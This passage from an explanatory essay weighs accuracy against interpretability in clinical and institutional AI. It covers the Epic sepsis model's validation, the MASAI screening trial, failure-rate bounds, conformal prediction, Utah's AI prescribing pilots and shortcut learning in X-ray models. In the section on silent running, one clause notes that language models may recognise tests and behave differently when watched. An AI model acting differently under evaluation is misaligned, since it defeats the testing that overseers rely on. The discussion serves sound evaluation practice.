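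In an invented example, a hospital compares two models for detecting a condition. Among patients of tested kinds, the black box catches 90% of cases and the readable model 86%, so the black box's advantage, g, is 4 percentage points. Among patients of untested kinds, the black box catches 40% and the readable model 80%, so the black box's disadvantage, l, is 40 points. The two models catch equally many cases when untested kinds make up 4/44, or about 9%, of patients with the condition, which is the break-even share.

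| Untested share of the 400 cases | Black box finds | Readable model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 | 344 |
| 5% | 350 | 342.8 |
| 10% | 340 | 341.6 |
| 20% | 320 | 339.2 |

When 10% of cases are of untested kinds, the black box finds 324 of the 360 cases of tested kinds but only 16 of the other 40. The readable model finds an average of 309.6 and 32, respectively. So a model that does clearly better in testing can do slightly worse in use at that share.

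The rule is hard to apply mainly because l concerns untested cases, so nobody has measured it. But the hospital can work out the worst case, because a loss can't exceed 100 points. With a gain of 4 points, the black box is sure to find more cases if the untested share is below 4/104, or 3.8%. This limit rises to about 17% with a gain of 20 points and falls to 0.5% with a gain of half a point. Few hospitals could show that their untested cases are as rare as 0.5%.

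If staff can recognise unfamiliar cases, they can send those to the readable model and the rest to the black box. With a 10% share of unfamiliar cases, this would find 324 + 32 = 356 cases, more than either model finds alone. Unfamiliar cases can be hard to recognise, however. A child is easy to spot, but a patient whose blood pressure came from a new kind of monitor may look the same as everyone else in the records.

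The rule leaves out false alarms and counts every missed case equally, even if the unfamiliar patients are sicker. It also doesn't account for who those patients are. If the untested 5% in the table were all children, the black box would find about seven more cases in total than the readable model but half as many of the children's cases. The share of unfamiliar patients can also grow after the hospital has chosen a model. The readable model might do worse than the black box on unfamiliar patients too, in which case the black box is better whatever their share.

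In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that people can resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without moral judgements once they specify where and for what purpose they will use a model. In their view, either some model satisfies both aims, or one option is clearly better on grounds of knowledge alone. The break-even rule can give such an answer if all that matters is the number of cases found. But a hospital has already made a moral judgement when it decides to count only the total and not the children separately.

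### Reasons owed to the people affected

The rule also leaves out what institutions owe to the people they make decisions about. Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Proof that the model was accurate on average would not have given them a reason. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people in this position have a right to reasons.

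Vredenburgh adopts an account of rights in which a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not impose too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh thinks this ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.

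Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something went wrong, citing the case of Kyle Behm. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and would not know how to interpret a red score unless the employer explained what the test was for and why it was relevant to the job.

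Vredenburgh limits the burden of explanation by requiring only the general rules behind a decision and the reasons for them. Knowing a general rule can help people contest a decision. For example, an Australian welfare system looked for overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Take a hypothetical fruit picker who earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in all 26. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake and prove it with her payslips.

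That system's rule was simple. But for a black box, Vredenburgh would let the institution keep the complex model and explain its decisions with a simpler approximation. This right therefore need not rule out black boxes, though the explanations may be less useful. Even the better approximations in Selbæk and Hammer's tests missed part of what the black boxes computed, so someone could spend months contesting a rule that had little to do with her own result.

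Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. The dispute matters much more for some uses than for others. A ward patient mostly needs a nurse to come in time, and she doesn't have to plan her life around eCART's rules. A fired teacher may need to clear her name or find out what to do differently in her next job. So an accuracy gain that justifies a black box on the ward might not justify one in the school system.

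### Whether people meet the standard themselves

Some defenders of black boxes reply that human decision-makers can't really explain themselves either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use this to argue against demanding more of models. Human decisions depend partly on hunches and first impressions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then sincerely give some other reason. People accept such reasons anyway, because a few sentences about the deciding factor are usually enough for practical purposes, and they don't ask a judge to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that models used for the same decisions should give the same kind of everyday reasons, and that demanding an explanation of their inner workings is a double standard.

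Zerilli and colleagues think this double standard could do harm. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that it could keep neural networks out of the fields that have most to gain from them. They do support a right to explanation, so they don't claim that performance is always enough.

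Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the plane's stabilising software the wrong angle, and the software pushed the nose down. The everyday explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. They also argue that people can inspect and redesign software far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how it decides.

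They also doubt that everyday reasons are always available. A neural network that recognises dogs may rely on a quantity such as one pixel's value to the seventh power divided by the cube of another's, which corresponds to no ordinary belief about dogs. A separate program can generate an approximate reason, but nobody can check whether it is the real one.

The crash does not fully support Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument. The stabilising software was not a learned black box, and the fault got through even though engineers could read the design. Testing the software with a broken sensor could have exposed the problem. The case shows that investigators should have access to a system's design, not that every user needs an explanation of every output. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about responsibility is stronger, though they accept that it can be outweighed, for example if a higher standard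 would prevent a breakthrough.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes work by researchers who agree with Zerilli and colleagues that people deceive themselves about how well they understand human decision-makers, and that holding "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms to a higher standard may harm society. The magazine's writer replies that "yet more accurate" is an important qualification, which needs clear evidence in each field. Even if a black box is no more opaque than a doctor, a readable model is less opaque than either, so the comparison with people is no reason to prefer the black box to a readable model.

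### Conditions that favour performance

Performance is a stronger reason to use a black box when users soon find out whether its predictions were right. On a hospital ward, staff usually learn within a day or two whether a patient has deteriorated, so if eCART began to miss cases, the hospital could notice within weeks. The feedback isn't perfect, because a nurse who responds to an alert may prevent the deterioration and make a correct alert look false. Feedback is much worse in hiring. The companies that rejected Kyle Behm never learned how he would have done the job, and a test could screen out good applicants for years without any record of its errors.

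A stable setting helps because test results stay relevant and the share of unfamiliar cases stays small. AlphaFold benefits from this stability because proteins obey the same physics in every laboratory and from year to year. It can still go wrong on unusual proteins, but a biologist has no reason to think that its accuracy depends on the laboratory. Cancer treatment lacks this stability because hospitals treat different patients and new drugs keep arriving.

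It also matters whether people can undo a model's errors, and this may differ between false alarms and misses. If a sepsis model raises a false alarm about a baby, doctors can stop the antibiotics, although the baby may already have had side effects. If the model misses an infection, the baby may die. Good test results might therefore justify starting treatment when the model raises an alarm, but not ignoring symptoms when it doesn't. Nobody could take back an overdose that dose-AI recommended, so its users would need much stronger evidence.

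Independent checks can catch a model's errors before anyone relies on its output. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine such checks in astronomy in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and algorithms must fill the gaps with assumptions. Analysis is slow. The famous black hole image published in 2019 used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods provide independent checks, and they see little need for explanations in those cases.

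The checks have to be independent, however. Doboszewski and Elder warn that physicists don't fully understand their simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. If astronomers trained a neural network on those simulations and then used the same simulations to check its images, the images and the simulations could be wrong in the same way.

Finally, the gain has to be large compared with the best readable model, not just with whatever the institution uses now. The heart attack survey clearly fails this test because the best black box barely beat the EBM, so even a small risk of error on unfamiliar cases would be a reason to choose the EBM. AlphaFold passes easily because it has no readable competitor. eCART is harder to judge. It raises far fewer false alarms than NEWS, but the Yale comparison did not include an EBM, which might have eliminated many of the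 same false alarms.

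## What it takes to demonstrate performance

A black box can be called reliable only if someone has measured its performance, and some measurements support the claim far better than others. Developers usually begin by testing a model on records they already have. Other institutions may then test it on their own records, hospitals may run it on current patients without acting on its predictions, and a few models are tested in randomized trials. Each step can expose errors that the earlier ones can't.

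### Tests on existing records

The easiest test is internal. Developers hold out part of their data, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the held-out part. This exposes overfitting, where a model has been fitted to chance details of its training cases, but not faults that run through all the data. If the records wrongly label some patients as having had sepsis, a model that repeats those errors will score better for it. The test also misses shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the available data but have no lasting connection with it. People sometimes find these by inspecting the model.

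External validation catches faults peculiar to the developers' own data, but many models never undergo it. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of black-box models that predict violent behaviour. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies reported external validation and only eight reported calibration. The reviewers used a guideline of more than 20 violent outcomes per input variable, and half of the 40 models had fewer than ten, so overfitting is likely. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of work on sepsis in intensive care, found external validation in fewer than half of the studies. Many of the studies also used the same few public databases, so they are not fully independent of each other.

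### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, and hundreds of them adopted its model for predicting sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, all but 183 got timely antibiotics anyway.

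The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's explanation for the discrepancy. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict that doctors will recognise sepsis, and it does so at about the time they recognise it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. An internal test could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out records were labelled the same way.

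The first version of the model was a penalized logistic regression, in which the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, so complexity did not cause the problem. Hospitals couldn't inspect the model because it was proprietary. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who saw that in a published list of weights might well have objected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems.

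| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second was better at every site. This doesn't show that boosted trees caused the improvement, because Epic also changed the labels and added local tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

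Even the new figures depend on the unit of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each individual prediction counts. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Testing on live patients

In silent running, a model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This can reveal problems that tidied historical records may hide, such as blood results reaching the software hours late or nurses leaving a field blank until the end of a shift. It can't show whether staff would respond usefully to an alert. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is using its output, which is a safe assumption for a sepsis score but less safe for language models that can recognise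 tests.

Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions silently side by side, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. So the new version was already alerting staff when they measured it. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of a body fluid. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm may count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that the new alerts added little of this error.

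None of this shows that patients are better off with the model. To show that, researchers need to compare similar people with and without it, and randomization is the most dependable way to make the groups similar. A Swedish trial called MASAI did this for breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Software of this kind generally relies on neural networks, so a radiologist can't trace how it scores a scan.

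The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include cancers that the screening missed. The researchers decided in advance to count AI support as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes.

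| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

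ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports earlier results, a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload and 29% more cancers detected. The percentages in the table imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. So sensitivity rose mostly because screening found some 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11 or so. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm. These results can't separate the two groups, and they don't include deaths from breast cancer.

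The trial is still much stronger evidence than a high AUC, because it measured the radiologists and the AI working together on ordinary patients. Its results apply to that combination as it was in 2021 and 2022. A later version of the software, or a clinic with different scanners, could do worse, and only monitoring during use would catch this.

Monitoring finds a fault only after the model has affected some patients, and the outcomes may come late. A clinic, for example, has to wait two years to count its interval cancers. In the meantime, staff can watch the inputs and the alert rate. If the share of scans that the AI sends to two radiologists jumps from 10% to 15% in a month, something has changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the AI is making more errors.

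### How many cases support a claim

Suppose a model gets through n independent cases without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

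If a model has no failures in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, and with 500 cases it is 0.6%. One failure raises these bounds to about 4.7% and 0.9%. To show that a harm happens less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without it. The bound should be lower for worse failures, and the US Food and Drug Administration likewise asks for more evidence when more is at stake.

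The n in the formula counts only cases in which the failure could have happened. A sepsis model can miss sepsis only in patients who have it, and at MetroHealth sepsis was present in 1.8% of the encounters analyzed. At that rate, 500 encounters would include about nine cases, and a model that caught all nine could still have a miss rate of up to 28%. Collecting 500 cases would take about 28,000 encounters. Subgroups also need enough cases of their own. If a model makes no errors on 500 patients, 25 of whom are over 90, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% for all patients but 11% for those over 90.

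Cases also have to be independent. The Epic model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a hundred scores from one patient amount to far fewer than a hundred separate tests. If a developer tries ten versions of a model and reports the one with no failures, the bound is also too optimistic. Most importantly, the bound holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones.

### Simple and complex models when conditions change

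Some researchers think simple models are safer when future cases differ from past ones. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that where the rules change over time, as in medicine and finance, a model with more capacity mostly learns patterns that won't last. He accepts that large models do better where the rules are fixed, as in protein folding. He offers a five-part index for telling the two situations apart, which includes whether relationships in the data have been stable and whether models transfer between institutions.

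He trained models on loans made in 2011 and 2012 through the US lending platform LendingClub, then tested them on later loans. The AUC of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, fell from 0.720 to 0.681 by 2015–16. The AUC of a logistic regression on eight inputs rose by 0.020 to at least 0.694, above the transformer's. This supports his argument, although boosted trees started close to the transformer and lost only 0.020, ending at about 0.70.

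His second test, on deaths in intensive care, is less convincing.

| AUC | 2008–14 (training period) | 2015–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine inputs | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network, all numeric inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The neural network was more accurate than the regression in both later periods, so a hospital choosing between them in 2017 would have identified more of the patients at risk by using the network. Lukas counts the result as a win for the regression because its AUC barely moved. He also calls the 0.954 a training AUC. If he measured it on the network's training records, much of the drop is ordinary overfitting, which a held-out test would have revealed even if conditions had not changed.

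Lukas also compiled published comparisons from 15 fields, and his index matched the kind of model that performed better in 13. He describes this synthesis as exploratory and says he did not formally assess the studies for bias. He could include only fields with a published test under changed conditions, and he acknowledges that this leaves out some where complex models clearly win. In five of the 15, such as board games and protein structure, it was already known which kind of model performed better.

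Lukas classes ten fields as changing and counts simple models as the winners in eight, but he judges most of them on stability. After the change, the complex model was more accurate in three fields, including intensive care, and the two models tied in one. The sepsis comparison doesn't belong in the list, because Lukas treats Epic's first model as deep learning, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* and Wong and colleagues describe it as a penalized regression. That leaves five fields where the simple model was more accurate, in one case by 0.003. This is some evidence for simple models in unstable settings, but far too little to choose one without a test. Lukas recommends testing both on shifted data and adopting the complex model only if it is significantly better there.

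### Safeguards that need no explanation

A black box can also be safer if it signals when it is likely to be wrong. The simplest signal is a calibrated probability, since a doctor can treat a 55% chance of sepsis differently from a 95% chance. But the probability has to be calibrated at each hospital, because a score of 20 from Epic's second version is above the 60% threshold at Michigan and far below it at Emory.

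Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, that includes the right answer with a chosen probability, and it works with any model. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage from a model that estimates the probability of sepsis. It takes 99 past patients who were not used to train the model and, for each, subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high result means the model was badly wrong about that patient. The hospital takes the 90th smallest of the 99 results, say 0.7. For a new patient, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%. The set contains only "sepsis" if the model puts sepsis at 92%, but both answers if it puts sepsis at 55%.

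The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is the same sort of patient as the other 99, her result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. In general, with an accepted error rate of α, the set C(X) contains the true answer Y with probability

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though more of the sets will then contain both answers. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. A new kind of blood pressure monitor could break that assumption, and the guarantee would then fail without warning.

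The 90% is also an average. If nine in ten patients are adults, coverage could be 95% for adults and 45% for children. Coverage can also be lower than 90% among patients for whom the model gives a single answer. A set that contains both answers is always right, so if 40% of patients get such sets, all of the errors fall on the other 60%, and their error rate is about 17%. Hospitals can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but then they need enough past cases from each.

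When a set contains both answers, it makes sense for the model to abstain and pass the decision to a person. The kidney-allocation rules similarly passed unclear cases to XGBoost. Lukas suggests running a simple, readable model beside the black box and halting if the two diverge widely. Abstention helps only if someone has time to decide the cases the model passes on, and it can't catch an unfamiliar case if the model is confident but wrong.

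### Loosening oversight in stages

An institution can also begin with close human review and relax it as evidence builds. In October 2026, Utah began letting Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, states that it is not an endorsement, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm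 from the AI's outputs.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Upper bound on failures after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | – |

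For the AI to advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI could therefore still advance if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, which would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500, the upper bound would be about 7%. Many of these disagreements might be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably prefer different creams.

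The rule on serious adverse events is stricter, but in the first stage it tests the AI and two physicians together. Patients don't get unchecked prescriptions until the second stage. If the 500 patients include the first 100, that stage has 400, and if none of the 400 has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is 0.75%. The bound is much higher for small groups. Redness is harder to see in photographs of dark skin, and if ten of the 500 patients had dark skin, the failure rate for such patients could be as high as 26% even if none of the ten had a failure. In the third stage, if the AI wrote five bad prescriptions in a month, the 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of them, though a reported side effect would also trigger a review.

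These guarantees are fairly weak, but they may be adequate for acne, which the company chose partly because it is low-risk. The same approach is harder to defend in Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter about that pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. That is more review than in the acne pilot, but it is spread across 192 drugs. If each patient renews one drug, that averages six or seven patients per drug, and six renewals without an error are compatible with a failure rate of up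 to 39% for that drug.

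## How explanations reveal where a model will fail

Testing a model on more patients gives a tighter bound on its failure rate, but only for patients like the ones already tested. Knowing what the model bases its predictions on helps predict which other patients it will get wrong. This is especially useful for finding shortcuts, because a model that relies on them can score well on test data from the original source.

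In a hypothetical collection of chest X-rays, 95% of the images with pneumonia have a label in the corner, but only 5% of the others do. Signs in the lungs give the right answer only 80% of the time. Because training reduces errors, it will tend to produce a model that checks for the label. That model will score 95% on a test set held out from the same collection, because the label is just as reliable there. At a hospital that labels every X-ray, it will diagnose pneumonia in everyone.

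A model that used a reliable sign of pneumonia in the lungs could also score 95%, so developers can't tell the two models apart by their scores. But if the developers learn that their model uses the label, they can predict that it will fail wherever labels have nothing to do with pneumonia. They can check this by adding a label to X-rays of healthy patients and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

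### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to try on patients.

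The researchers were worried about the asthma pattern that London discusses. A readable but less accurate model had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the records because intensive care had worked so well for those with asthma. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

Testing the model on past patients could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home (invented numbers). A model that predicts 5% will look perfectly calibrated on the records, and one that predicts 25% will look badly wrong. But if a hospital uses the first model to decide whom to send home, it will send asthmatics home, and five times as many of them will die as the model predicted.

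The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they decided against using the networks because they could not find out what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

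Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained an additive model with pair terms, the same kind of model as an EBM, on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. On this data set the readable model was no less accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

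The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its graph for asthma showed this. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to edit the model. One is to delete the graph, which doesn't shift the average prediction because each of the model's graphs averages zero over the training patients. An asthmatic then gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is probably still too low for someone who might be sent home. The other is to redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors would have to decide by how much, since the records contain too few untreated asthmatics to estimate it. Either edit would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the old records, where asthmatics did have a lower risk, so a developer who judged models only by their test scores would reject it.

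The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital whose monitors record every heart rate would therefore give the model values that were absent from its training data.

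However, a graph doesn't explain why a pattern exists. The predicted risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 and that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, but the jump at 86 could also be an accident of the data. People could interpret the graph for asthma because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. Nobody confirmed the danger by experiment, which would have meant sending asthmatics with pneumonia home.

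### Neural networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

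At the two training hospitals, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. So about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

When Zech and colleagues scored the network separately at each hospital, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than the Indiana result. The combined score had therefore overstated the network's ability to find pneumonia, which was not really worse at Indiana.

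The researchers trained a network solely to tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it made heavy use of the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

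This did not prove that the pneumonia network used a patient's hospital to make its predictions, so Zech and colleagues built five data sets of 20,000 patients to test this, with half the patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
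|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on X-rays from the training hospitals, but its scores on X-rays from Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unbalanced data sets and absent in the balanced one. This is good experimental evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut.

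Keeping a model at one hospital may not avoid the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

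### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors using 408 COVID-19 images from a public collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from NIH. Because no source supplied both kinds of image, any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Other teams' data were worse. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) notes that most published detectors took their negative images from a database of children aged one to five, so a network could do well just by telling adults from children.

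DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second collection of images, all from the Valencia region of Spain, and tested each set of networks on both collections. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 on familiar sources to 0.76 on unfamiliar ones for one set of networks, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, each set lost roughly half or more of its advantage over guessing. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a neural network, had the same problem. To check whether the Spanish patients simply had fewer visible signs of disease, the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

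The researchers then used heat maps to see which parts of the images the networks were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the image edges or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained other networks to alter a negative image until it resembled a positive one. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often changed the markers and borders as well.

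The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. In the negative image, this raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. They also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in COVID-19 images, also raised the probability, but only to about 1%. These tests confirm that the markers affected the output, which the heat maps had only suggested. Because the numbers come from a few images, they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

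Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually audited hundreds of variants. The published detectors probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave described clinical use as "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

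Medical imaging models don't always rely on shortcuts this severe. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six more recent studies, and some models performed almost as well at new sites. The AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 for one COVID-19 model for CT scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a commercial prostate cancer product.

### Models trained without labels

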